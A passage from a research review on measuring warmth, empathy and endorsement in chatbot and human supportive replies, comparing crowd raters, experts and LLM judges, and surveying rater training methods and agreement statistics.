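In these experiments, raters gave single tweets yes/no labels for hate speech and offensive language. A difference of seven percentage points in hate speech labels therefore doesn't translate into points on a warmth scale. Kern and colleagues also warn that the effects may differ in other countries and cultures.

The reasons for these effects probably apply to warmth ratings too. Warmth, like offensiveness, is a matter of opinion, and raters often have to apply two overlapping concepts to the same text. Suppose a project asks how warm a reply to Mara is and whether it endorses her account of her sister. If the endorsement question comes first, raters may find it easier to keep the two apart, or they may give the reply that sides with her a lower warmth score because they have just noticed that it is unfair. The tweet experiments don't show which would happen,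 but they give good reason to be careful when comparing average warmth scores from projects with different questionnaires.

Ratings from LLM judges also change with the design of the task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 reasonable versions of the task, running each version three times. The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same version, 0.76 between versions, and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. Showing the models six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average, and asking them how confident they were raised it by 2.3 points.

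Across versions, the share of tweets labelled had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points for the models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 for the people in the earlier experiment. This comparison is rough because the models and the people saw different sets of versions. But a developer who runs an LLM judge twice with the same prompt and gets the same warmth scores learns very little about whether another sensible prompt would produce those scores.

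### How well interviewers judge the people they meet

Survey interviewers sometimes have to make subtle judgements about people, and researchers can check the accuracy of some of these, unlike ratings of warmth. In the US National Survey of Family Growth, interviewers guessed whether a household had children and whether the person they hoped to interview was currently sexually active. The survey organisation wanted to use the guesses to adjust its results for people who never took part. West (2011), in *Factors Impacting the Accuracy of Interviewer Observations*, compared the guesses with information the survey collected from people who took part.

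The interviewers were right 78% of the time about sexual activity and 72% of the time about children. They wrongly judged 57% of the inactive people to be active and missed 12% of the active ones. Those figures imply that about 77% of the people were active, so an interviewer who always said "active" would have been right almost as often. By the same calculation, always guessing "no children" would have been right about 71% of the time.

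Interviewers gave some sensible reasons and some ingenious ones, such as a man having the name Carol tattooed over his heart. West sorted the interviewers into four groups by the reasons they relied on. Five relied on age and little else. They missed fewer than 1% of the active people but judged 80% of the inactive people to be active. Even so, they made fewer errors overall (17%) than the 20 interviewers who focused on living arrangements and the household (25%). A crude rule can look accurate when most cases are alike. Similarly, a rater who gives high warmth scores to any reply containing a sympathetic phrase might do well on typical chatbot replies and fail on the exceptions that matter most.

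Late in the survey, the organisation gave interviewers a list of observable features that predicted sexual activity. False positives then became less likely relative to correct judgements, even after West allowed for the interviewers' experience. *A Practical Technique for Improving the Accuracy of Interviewer Observations* also reports a significant improvement from the list. The interviewers were not randomly assigned to receive it, so something else that changed at the time may have contributed, and West called for randomised tests. Because the list was written instruction, its success isn't evidence about training with feedback.

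Accuracy still varied substantially between interviewers after researchers had accounted for the household, the area and the interviewer's own characteristics, which suggests that raters should not be chosen by background alone. West and Li (2019) analysed more than 45,000 written justifications to look for an explanation.

### Rating rapport

Rapport between an interviewer and a respondent is closer to warmth and attunement, but there is no hidden fact to check it against, and survey researchers don't agree on what it is. The definitions in *Quantitative conversations* include a feeling of connection, ease of conversation and being "in tune". *Interviewing Practices, Conversational Practices, and Rapport* adds willingness to share sensitive information, eagerness to please and empathy. An interviewer could do well on one of these and badly on another.

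Garbarski, Schaeffer and Dykema (2013) split rapport into the interviewer's responsiveness and the respondent's engagement. They look for places in the interaction where each person could show these qualities. Looking for such opportunities is also useful when rating attunement. If a user's mood never changes, a chatbot has no chance to follow a change, and a rater who must still give a score has little evidence to base it on.

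Other researchers ask respondents to rate the rapport they felt, which an outside coder would have to infer. In a laboratory experiment described by Sun (2015), 12 interviewers each conducted two trial interviews, and respondents rated their rapport. The researchers then kept four interviewers with higher ratings and four with lower ones. Sun, Conrad and Kreuter (2021), in *The relationship between interviewer-respondent rapport and data quality*, found that respondents who felt more rapport disclosed more on highly sensitive questions, compared with moderately sensitive ones. Respondents reported about the same rapport by video as in person.

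*The Effect of Rapport on Data Quality in Face-to-Face Interviews* combined respondents' ratings of the interview on a four-point scale with interviewers' ratings on a six-point scale. The researchers reduced each scale to high or low and counted rapport as high only when both ratings were high. This definition reflects the idea that rapport is mutual, but it means that "a bit pleasant" and "very pleasant" count as the same answer.

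There is much less evidence on outside coders. In *Rapport building and witness memory*, two coders who did not know the research questions scored 13 behaviours in 16 witness interviews as absent, partly present or fully present. The researchers found very little precedent for coding rapport, so they wrote their own scheme. Survey methodology therefore offers plenty of guidance on how to ask about a subtle quality, but little evidence on how closely outside raters agree.

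### One standard or the rater's own view

Anyone writing instructions has to decide whether raters should apply a shared standard or give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, used what its researchers call a prescriptive approach, requiring its 36 raters to strictly follow extensive written guidelines.

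All three raters for a given language or country agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. The tweets were a random sample, and most ordinary tweets are presumably not hateful, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the guidelines settled the hard cases.

For warmth, a prescriptive instruction might be: "Score the care that the reply expresses towards Mara, and ignore whether it agrees with her about her sister." A descriptive one might be: "If you had written Mara's message, how warm would this reply feel to you?" A rater who scores the reply that sides with Mara higher for its loyalty has made a mistake under the prescriptive instruction, but not under the descriptive one. The descriptive question matches the model in which each rater has their own true value, and Beck likewise distinguishes tasks that look for one true label from tasks that try to learn from disagreement.

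Many instructions neither define warmth nor ask raters for their own reaction. If raters only see "How warm is this reply?", some will try to guess what the researcher means by warmth and others will report their own reaction. The researcher then can't tell whether two raters disagree about how warm the reply is or understood the task differently.

A strict standard isn't always better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) warn in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but usually misses part of the concept. Raters who counted apologies could agree almost perfectly and still give top marks to a form letter full of apologies.

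### Clear rules and extra pay

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) applied this distinction to 307 people labelling images. The researchers randomly assigned people to clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard, and to either basic pay of £4.50 or the same pay plus a possible £3 bonus for accuracy.

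People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than people with the vague standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by 3%. The group with both was the most accurate, at about 87%, but also the slowest, taking 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group. Even counting the extra time, rules were a cheaper way to improve accuracy than the bonus. People with rules also found their instructions more helpful and reported trouble with fewer images.

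Laux and colleagues could score each image label as right or wrong. A warmth rating can only be accurate by somebody's definition, so a similar gain in accuracy would mean that raters were following the instructions more closely. A bonus is even harder to apply to warmth ratings because it requires an answer key. If that key is the majority's score, the bonus pays raters to guess what other people will say instead of reporting what they think.

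### Clearer instructions and the rater's background

Political scientists face a similar problem when they label speeches and news articles. Nakamura and two colleagues, all doctoral students, took one labelling task from each of 14 published studies. They labelled 100 texts per study, following a codebook (a written set of rules for assigning labels) without any practice or discussion. Their agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. One difficulty with emotive rhetoric was deciding whether the customary thanks and praise in parliamentary speeches counted. Raters of chatbot replies face much the same question when a model opens with "Thank you for sharing that with me".

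The researchers rewrote the codebook for one task with low agreement, which involved rating how political texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics. They clarified the definitions, specified what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from their having written the new rules themselves and seen the texts before.

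Their experiment with crowd workers is a fairer test. They randomly assigned 10 workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and all of them labelled the same 20 texts. The new codebook's clearer rules made the workers more consistent with one another, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.36. The workers' agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66%. This increase was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the clearer rules brought the workers closer to the researchers' reading is weak.

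In the same study, Nakamura and colleagues tested whether some crowd workers agreed with the researchers more than others. Among 165 workers, those who often followed the news agreed about 6 percentage points more than those who didn't, and those with a bachelor's degree about 5 points more than those without. Both differences shrank and were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for all the characteristics together and for which tasks each worker had done. Political knowledge and related coursework didn't reliably predict agreement either. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality depends more on the text and the coding rules than on the coder.

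That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. The analysis was exploratory, with only about 11 workers per task. In the fuller analysis, the estimated advantage for graduates was 3.3 points (standard error 3.7), so a difference large enough to matter is still possible. "Quality" was also measured as agreement with three doctoral students, who often disagreed with each other.

A characteristic can also affect labels without making a rater better or worse by that measure. In Beck's work on hate speech, raters' first language influenced their labels. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which conservative labellers were less likely to flag anti-Black language. The political study didn't examine clinical experience or practice at rating conversations, so it can't show whether a psychiatrist or a trained observer would rate warmth differently from a crowd worker.

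## What untrained crowd raters see and miss

Two studies from 2026 compare crowd raters with specialists on conversations in which someone describes a problem and gets a reply. Kumar and colleagues used communication scholars as the specialists, and *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues) used people from a professional counselling programme. Crowd raters differed from the specialists in both studies, and often rated replies higher for understanding or comfort, but the reasons are much less clear.

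### Twenty-one questions about 200 conversations

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four collections. In the first, pairs of Mechanical Turk workers talked about an upsetting experience. In the second, Reddit users answered posts about mental health. The third held written responses to troubles that people had recorded aloud, and the fourth held four-minute text chats about a problem at work. Each collection had its own questions, 21 across all four, so each of the three experts, who also co-wrote the study, gave 1,050 scores.

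Crowd ratings already existed for the first three collections, and the researchers gathered new ones for the fourth. Between one and 11 crowd raters scored each conversation. The researchers compared the average of those scores with the experts' median, which should make the crowd look better than comparing single raters would.

The crowd still did much worse. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. These figures come from the preprint, which gives the second as 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. The values in its table have a median of 0.33. Kumar and colleagues have since published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, where the abstract describes the crowd as less reliable than language models but gives no kappa.

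| What the question asks about | Experts with each other | Experts with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Practical support, such as advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Attempts to explore the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Turning the conversation to oneself | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Questions that encourage the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Whether the person would feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
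| Whether the person would feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Showing understanding through paraphrase | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed most about behaviour with observable signs, such as asking a question, and less about whether a response communicated understanding. Agreement about understanding was 0.62 for one pair of experts but only 0.26 and 0.29 for the other two pairs. The first pair evidently shared an interpretation that the third expert didn't, and this looks more like a lasting difference than carelessness. One expert had trained with another, which could explain the pattern, but the table doesn't show which expert is which.

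Understanding is not always the hardest thing to rate. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used similar categories for remarks made in therapy sessions. Its human raters agreed least about emotional reactions and reflection, and agreed more about interpretation, which covers communicating an understanding. How hard a question is to answer consistently seems to depend on the conversations and the raters as well as on its wording.

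Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, put most weight on the questions, saying in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "the quality of the framework really matters". That is a fair reading of the experts' results, but it explains much less about the crowd's. When experts agreed with each other on a question, the crowd was only slightly more likely to agree with them (a correlation of 0.17 across the 21 questions). Advice is about the easiest thing for experts to rate, but the crowd's scores for it still matched theirs poorly.

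The crowd agreed with the experts more on warmth, compassion and concern (0.70) than on any other question, and more than the experts agreed with each other. That is partly because the median of three experts is steadier than one expert's score, so the figure doesn't mean that the crowd outdid the experts. A different group of crowd raters reached only 0.14 on whether the recipient would feel cared for. It may be easier to judge warmth in the words than to predict its effect on someone else. However, the crowd raters who scored warmth had received up to an hour of training, so their result is weak evidence about raters with none.

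### One remark, four readings

In one of the chats about work, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts marked this as dismissing the other person's emotions, because it treated a particular bad experience as something that happens to everyone. Of the four crowd raters, one thought the remark validated the person's emotions, another that it encouraged them to say more, and a third that it showed understanding. Only the fourth agreed with the experts.

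The scores for the whole chat differed in the same way. Experts found that the supporter never encouraged the person to elaborate or showed understanding. The crowd rated encouragement 2 ("slightly") and understanding 3 ("somewhat") on five-point scales.

"We all" can be a brush-off or a friendly way of telling someone they are not alone, and tone of voice would normally show which was meant. Nobody can ask the recipient of this remark, because the partner with the trouble in these chats was not human. The experts' reading is well argued and probably right as a rule for training supporters, but it is harder to show that the rater who saw validation was wrong.

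In 48% of the chats that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because a chat counted as dismissive only if at least two of the three experts had scored it that way. Some chats also had many more crowd raters than experts, which made it more likely that at least one would dissent.

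In another example, the reply to a lonely Reddit user included "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" Everyone agreed that this explored the user's situation, but the crowd rater gave it the top score, while the experts rated it weak because it was superficial and handed the work of support back to the user or their friends. As evidence of understanding, the experts chose "Being alone is difficult", which paraphrases the user's feelings, while the crowd rater chose "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the person replying.

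### Inflated empathy scores

The crowd's average score was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. In the Reddit collection, crd raters found strong communication of understanding in 50% of conversations, while experts found it in 20%. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation. A developer who relied on crowd scores alone would therefore judge a model to be more empathic than these experts would.

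Inflated ratings also lower the agreement figures, because weighted kappa counts leniency as disagreement. Leniency may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.58 and 0.33, and reporting a consistency figure alongside each kappa would show how much.

Generosity towards the supporter is the obvious explanation for inflated scores, but a general preference for higher numbers or random error could also produce them. Three of the 21 questions are about faults: unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing emotions. A generous rater should give *lower* scores on those, so if the crowd scored higher on them too, one of the other explanations is more likely. Random error can raise scores because, when a behaviour is absent, the experts' score is already at the bottom of the scale and a careless rater can only err upwards. This applies to the chat about wishing things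 were different, where the experts gave the lowest possible scores for encouragement and understanding. The count of 18 combines praise and criticism, so it can't be used to separate generosity from error.

### Comfort, new perspectives and endorsement

The questions in the first study don't ask whether a supporter took sides. Chi and colleagues built their scheme around that. They divided supportive replies into three kinds of behaviour, which a single reply can combine:

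- *Soothing* covers accepting the person's feelings, calming them, and conveying that they are valued or cared about. Warmth belongs here.
- *Reframing* covers offering another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern, or disagreeing with the person's view of who is to blame.
- *Endorsement* covers agreeing with the person's account of causes or motives, agreeing about blame, and raising the emotional temperature.

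By this scheme, both replies to Mara soothe, but only the siding reply endorses.

The researchers collected 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting communities and half from advice communities. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as their licensed therapist. Two LLM judges then scored the replies on nine behaviours, three for each kind. For each behaviour, a judge decided whether it was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4.

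Replies in the friend and therapist styles both soothed more than the default replies, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. The friend style also raised endorsement by 0.21 and slightly reduced reframing, while the therapist style lowered endorsement by 0.10 and raised reframing by 0.22. Most of the extra endorsement was agreement about motives and blame, in fairly calm language. Across all the replies, soothing and endorsement were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), so a rater can't infer from a reply's comforting tone whether it also takes sides.

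### Two experts and 94 crowd raters

To check the scheme against human judgement, Chi and colleagues chose 30 posts with their 90 replies, deliberately including replies with both high and low endorsement. Two raters from the professional counselling programme at the researchers' university independently scored 60 of the replies without knowing which style each was in. The raters had clinical training, but the researchers mention no practice rounds with feedback on this scheme.

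The crowd raters were 94 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each read one post and its three replies in random order, then answered a simplified version of the same questions. Every reply got about three crowd ratings. The raters didn't learn until afterwards that a language model had written the replies.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
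| 95% confidence interval | 0.58 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.85 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Reliability of one crowd rater, ICC(2,1) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.12 to 0.38 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Crowd average against expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Crowd raters agreed poorly on everything they rated and hardly at all on endorsement. A summary table in the study gives slightly lower figures for soothing (0.27) and reframing (0.26), but the differences don't change this finding.

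The experts also found endorsement the hardest to judge. With only two raters and 60 replies, the interval for their agreement runs from almost none to fairly good, and one rater's unusual reading could have decided the result. That interval overlaps with the crowd's, so these data are weak evidence that professionals judge endorsement more consistently than lay people. The evidence of a professional advantage is much stronger for soothing, where the two intervals are far apart.

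The rating scheme may explain some of the disagreement between raters. They score a behaviour's strength only after deciding that it is present, yet for agreement about blame, the lowest strength is defined as no agreement at all. A rater could reasonably mark a neutral reply as either "absent" or "present, strength 1". This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the soothing questions have the same flaw and the experts agreed well on those.

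The conditions also favoured the experts. They had 60 replies in which to get used to the scale, whereas each crowd rater had only three. Because different crowd raters rated different posts, differences in their leniency counted fully against the crowd.

The crowd did better on endorsement, the last row of the table. The average crowd score agreed with the average expert score (0.41) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.40). That is surprisingly high, because three raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.08 have a combined reliability of only about 0.21 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and averages that noisy shouldn't track anything very closely. Chance is a likely reason in a sample this small.

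### How much endorsement the crowd missed

Chi and colleagues also looked at whether crowd raters noticed a behaviour at all, regardless of how strong they thought it was. For each case in which both experts had marked one of the nine behaviours as present, they checked whether most of the crowd raters had marked it too. For endorsement, the crowd found 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. The confidence interval is 42% to 75%, which is probably too narrow because one reply could supply up to three of the 30 cases.

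The study presents this as a blind spot around endorsement. The other half of the results points to a different interpretation:

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the crowd when both experts marked it present | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Judged absent by the crowd when both experts marked it absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Average of the two rates | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73% |

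The averages, which are the balanced accuracy described earlier, are practically identical. By this measure, the crowd could tell whether a reply showed endorsement as well as it could tell whether one showed soothing. But raters were readier to say that a reply was soothing, and did so in 41% of the cases where both experts saw no soothing. They were reluctant to call anything endorsement.

Part of this may be a sensible response to how common each behaviour is. In the full set of replies, the soothing behaviours appeared in 80% to 93% and the endorsing ones in 19% to 40%, so a rater who is unsure does well to guess that a reply soothes and doesn't endorse. Because replies without soothing were rare, the 59% figure must also be based on few cases.

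A majority vote of crowd raters would still miss about two in five cases of endorsement. If raters miss these cases because they have a high threshold, flagging a reply when even one rater in three sees endorsement would catch more of them, but it would also produce more false alarms. This wouldn't work if raters were unable to see endorsement at all.

Lay people's readiness to see soothing fits the inflated scores in the first study. In both studies, they credited supporters with good things that specialists couldn't find in the text. But they didn't report too much endorsement, so they weren't simply saying yes to every question.

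### Equally helpful

Crowd raters also scored how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.87 for the friend style, 2.78 for the therapist style and 2.73 for the default. Before collecting the data, Chi and colleagues had decided to treat the friend and therapist styles as equivalent if they differed by less than half a point. The estimated difference was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, which is well within that margin.

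The results are less conclusive for how desirable raters found the replies. The friend style averaged 2.93 and the therapist style 2.67. The differences among the three styles were not statistically significant (p = 0.085), but raters may still have mildly preferred the friend style.

These results support the researchers' main practical point, that asking raters about helpfulness won't reveal which style endorses more. But raters may have noticed endorsement and not minded it, and endorsement may still affect helpfulness ratings. In the full set of replies, the friend and therapist styles differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations on endorsement. Even if each standard deviation of endorsement raised helpfulness by 0.3 standard deviations, the friend style would gain less than 0.1 standard deviations, which a study of 94 people could easily miss. A more direct test would relate endorsement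 to helpfulness across individual replies instead of comparing the styles' averages.

### Why crowd raters and experts differ

Kumar and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap they found. Crowd raters may have put in less effort, judged the supporter's intentions instead of the words, or lacked a theory of what good support consists of.

The crowd's ratings of advice are consistent with low effort. Noticing advice doesn't require a theory of empathy, yet the crowd's scores for practical support matched the experts' at only 0.34. *Explication and tests of a dual-process theory of supportive message outcomes* shows how inattention might blur ratings. In an experiment, Bodie asked 192 students to imagine an academic failure and gave them a supportive message of higher or lower quality, distracting some of them. The quality of the message mattered most when the students were both motivated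 and able to think about it, and least when they were neither.

Raters who skim may also give good and poor replies similar scores. Bodie also expected inattentive students to rely more on surface cues, such as the helper's looks, but found little sign that they did. Inattention may explain low agreement better than it explains generous scores, unless some of that generosity comes from error at the bottom of the scale. However, his students were imagining themselves as recipients, and paid raters may behave differently.

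Crowd workers sometimes rate carefully. In *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk*, workers judging qualities such as emotional tone reached intraclass correlations between 0.72 and 0.95, although one narrower item, whether the writer felt strong, reached only 0.48. The raters recruited by Chi and colleagues also seem to have read the replies, since they identified the style of a reply 48% of the time, against 33% for guessing, mostly by recognising the therapist.

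Judging by intention would explain the generosity more directly, because raters who do so will forgive a clumsy sentence that is meant well. The rater who took "I reconnected with an old friend" as a sign of understanding may have been responding to goodwill, or may have thought that a similar experience helps one person understand another.

A proper test would keep the words the same and change what raters believe about the writer. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which people felt more heard when they believed a human had written the response they received. Beliefs about the writer can therefore affect ratings, at least among recipients. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used a suitable design for answers to patients' questions. They varied whether a physician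 or a chatbot had written the answer and, separately, whether readers thought it came from a physician or a chatbot.

Neither of the two main studies varied beliefs about the sender. Kumar and colleagues' data would allow a rough check, because crowd raters in one collection also scored the writer's effort. If intention drives crowd raters' judgements, their effort scores should predict their ratings of feeling understood more strongly than the experts' effort scores predict the experts' ratings.

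Research has found that most lay people write moderately empathic messages when asked to comfort someone. Kumar and colleagues reason from this that people who can't write a highly empathic message may not recognise one. Two experiments on messages to bereaved people offer some support. They concern person-centred messages, which acknowledge the other person's feelings and help them explore those feelings. In *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance*, participants preferred moderately person-centred messages to poor ones, but thought moderately and highly person-centred messages were equally effective.

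However, High and Dillard combined 23 studies and found that perceived effectiveness rose steadily with person-centredness. Person-centredness was linked more strongly to perceived effectiveness than to actual effectiveness. People who don't know the theory can evidently recognise better support much of the time, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This explanation is also somewhat circular. The experts apply a theory and their scores are the standard, so anyone with a different idea of good support will seem to lack skill. In one collection, the crowd's scores were closer than the experts' to the scores given by the people who had received the responses. Having the theory in writing isn't enough either, since Chi and colleagues gave their crowd raters simplified definitions of all nine behaviours and still found poor agreement.

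Neither design can separate the three explanations, because the experts differed from the crowd in several ways. They had professional knowledge, rated far more material and, in the first study, had a stake in the research as its authors. An experiment could test each explanation separately by randomly assigning crowd raters to receive higher pay for careful work, a different account of who wrote the replies, or a short lesson on empathic communication. If only the lesson brought their scores closer to the experts', lack of theory would be the best explanation.

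## How raters are trained and what training achieves

Raters who score recordings of therapists, doctors or parents usually train for weeks or months. They learn how their scores compare with someone else's, and often can't start work until the scores agree closely enough. Crowd raters rarely get any of this training. Training seems to make raters agree more, but few studies have an untrained comparison group, and agreement on emotional qualities can stay low even after long practice.

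### From the manual to a pass mark

Rater training starts with a manual that defines each quality and describes what a rater might see or hear. *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System* (Holtrop, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed account of a scheme for measuring how thoroughly group leaders taught each part of a parenting programme. The scheme has 76 items on matters such as setting limits and showing children affection, and raters score each item from 0 to 6 for a whole session. Before recruiting other raters, the lead researcher and a graduate assistant scored 18 sessions separately. Their agreement (ICC) was below 0.50 on 15 items, so they reviewed those items and rewrote some of them. It was sensible to do this first, because practice won't help raters much with an item that its own authors score inconsistently.

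A manual also needs anchor examples, which illustrate particular scores and explain the reasons for them. Heinisch, Galeris and colleagues (2019), in *Mothers With Postpartum Psychiatric Disorders*, took examples from their own videos for a set of scales on how sensitively mothers respond to their infants. A manual for rating replies to Mara could give the reply that only accepts her feelings a 6 out of 7 for warmth, citing the words "a long, lonely evening". It could also give a 6 to the reply that sides with her, and explain that blaming the sister doesn't affect the warmth score. The two examples would show raters that this scheme doesn't count loyalty as part of warmth.

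Next, raters practise on recordings and get feedback. Holtrop and colleagues' trainees spent 15 weeks learning about the parenting programme and scoring practice videos. They then scored two videos a week, and the researchers compared each trainee's scores with a lead rater's. *ComOn-Coaching* (Niglio de Figueiredo, Krippeit and colleagues, 2018), a trial of communication coaching for cancer doctors, used discussion instead. Its two raters, both psychologists with experience of consultations with cancer patients, met for eight sessions of three to four hours. They scored recorded consultations and discussed their differences until they reached acceptable agreement. Such meetings are called calibration sessions.

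Trainees who compare their ratings with a lead rater's learn that person's reading of the manual, including any mistakes. Two raters who discuss their differences may settle on a reading that nobody else shares, and their agreement will look as high as if they had settled on the usual one.

Studies should leave practice material out of their results, because raters have already heard the answers to it. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, a 2026 study of patients' questions, two lay raters practised on 200 questions in three rounds and met after each round to settle their differences. The researchers left those questions out of their later experiments.

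Many projects also set a pass mark. Holtrop and colleagues required each trainee to score at least six sessions and reach an average ICC above 0.70 with a lead rater. One of the five trainees, an undergraduate, never reached that ICC and contributed no scores. Heinisch and colleagues set a higher pass mark, a kappa above 0.85, for five postgraduate psychology students, who trained weekly for six months.

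A pass mark gives trainees a target, but it also removes those who disagree too much with the lead rater. If a fifth of trainees leave for this reason, the rest will agree more than the whole group would have, even if practice taught them nothing. Those who leave may have had a defensible reading of the rating scheme. This matters most for qualities such as warmth, where a thoughtful person could hold a different view from the lead rater's.

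Once raters have passed, they mostly work alone, and two people score only a sample of the material. Holtrop and colleagues had two raters for 36 of their 184 sessions. In *Formality in psychotherapy*, a study of trainee therapists in Hong Kong, Lee, Chui and colleagues (2022) had two raters for 61 of 156 sessions. The published reliability comes from that sample, and the other sessions depend on one person continuing to score the same way. Holtrop and colleagues therefore repeated their reliability checks and held bi-weekly meetings to watch videos. They also gave each rater sessions from different parenting groups, so that a good impression of one group wouldn't carry over from week to week.

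Training raters and scoring sessions takes a lot of time. Holtrop and colleagues' raters spent 380 hours scoring about 247 hours of video, not counting their training. *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that a 20-minute piece of counselling takes between 85 minutes and two hours to score, including training. Raters also leave, and their replacements need training. A chat transcript takes much less time to read than a session takes to watch, so training would probably make up a larger share of the time needed to rate a chatbot.

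### Frame-of-reference training

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a common standard. Raters learn what each quality means, see examples of good, middling and poor performance, practise scoring, and hear how their scores differ from agreed ones and why. The method comes from organisational psychologists' research on managers rating their staff. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues (2024) adapted it for rating residents, who are doctors in specialist training, as they taught groups of colleagues and students. Three clinicians who had developed the rating form first agreed on scores for three simulated teaching sessions. Those scores were the standard for new raters, who attended a three-hour workshop.

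An older kind of training warns raters about common errors such as leniency and the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every specific score. These warnings can make scores less accurate. Rater A, whose warmth scores were always two points above rater B's, may have been the accurate one, but a warning about leniency might still persuade A to mark everything down. Frame-of-reference training is less likely to cause this because it teaches A what a 5 looks like.

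In *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt combined studies of people rating performance at work and found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. An updated review by Roch, Woehr and colleagues, *Rater Training Revisited* (2012), put the effect at 0.50, which is still worthwhile. Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to experts' agreed scores, so trainees who learn the experts' mistakes also count as more accurate.

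In *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), Blanch-Hartigan, Andrzejewski and Hill reviewed attempts to train people in judgements that can be checked without a panel of experts, such as which emotion somebody meant to express. Practice and feedback helped more than instruction alone, which supports the distinction between training and a written manual. But to rate attunement, a rater must both recognise the emotion and judge whether a reply responded to it.

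### Before and after training

Frey-Vogel and colleagues report the largest gain. Six paediatric faculty members learned to rate 23 teaching behaviours as absent, partly present or consistently present. Their ICC rose from 0.04 before the workshop to 0.64 after it, and exact agreement with the experts' scores rose by 36%. All six were already involved in residents' education, so the low initial ICC suggests that their professional experience had not given them a common standard for using this form.

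No comparison group used the form twice without a workshop. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the form, or from the guidebook that accompanied the training. Frey-Vogel and colleagues suggest testing the guidebook by itself, which would be useful because clearer written rules alone made crowd workers more consistent in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment. The estimates may also be very imprecise because there were only three training videos.

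The trained raters then scored 48 recordings of real teaching by 16 residents. Differences between raters, including their different views of particular residents and items, accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in scores, but stable differences between residents accounted for just 2.9%. Although the raters had become consistent, their scores did little to distinguish better teachers from weaker ones. Frey-Vogel and colleagues think the residents, all in the last stage of their training, may have been similarly competent. On the item closest to warmth, creating "a respectful and open climate", residents averaged 1.61 out of 2, so most were near the top of the scale.

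In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), a small team of raters in the United States rated online comments part-time for ten weeks. They began with three 90-minute group training sessions and two and a half hours of practice alone. The researchers revised the definitions during training in response to the raters' feedback, then left them unchanged. Every week after that, a researcher met each group to report how well its members had agreed and to discuss difficult examples.

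Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared the result with an earlier set of labels from crowd raters, who had worked from a template without feedback. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

| Quality | Earlier crowd raters | Raters with training and weekly meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Constructiveness | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

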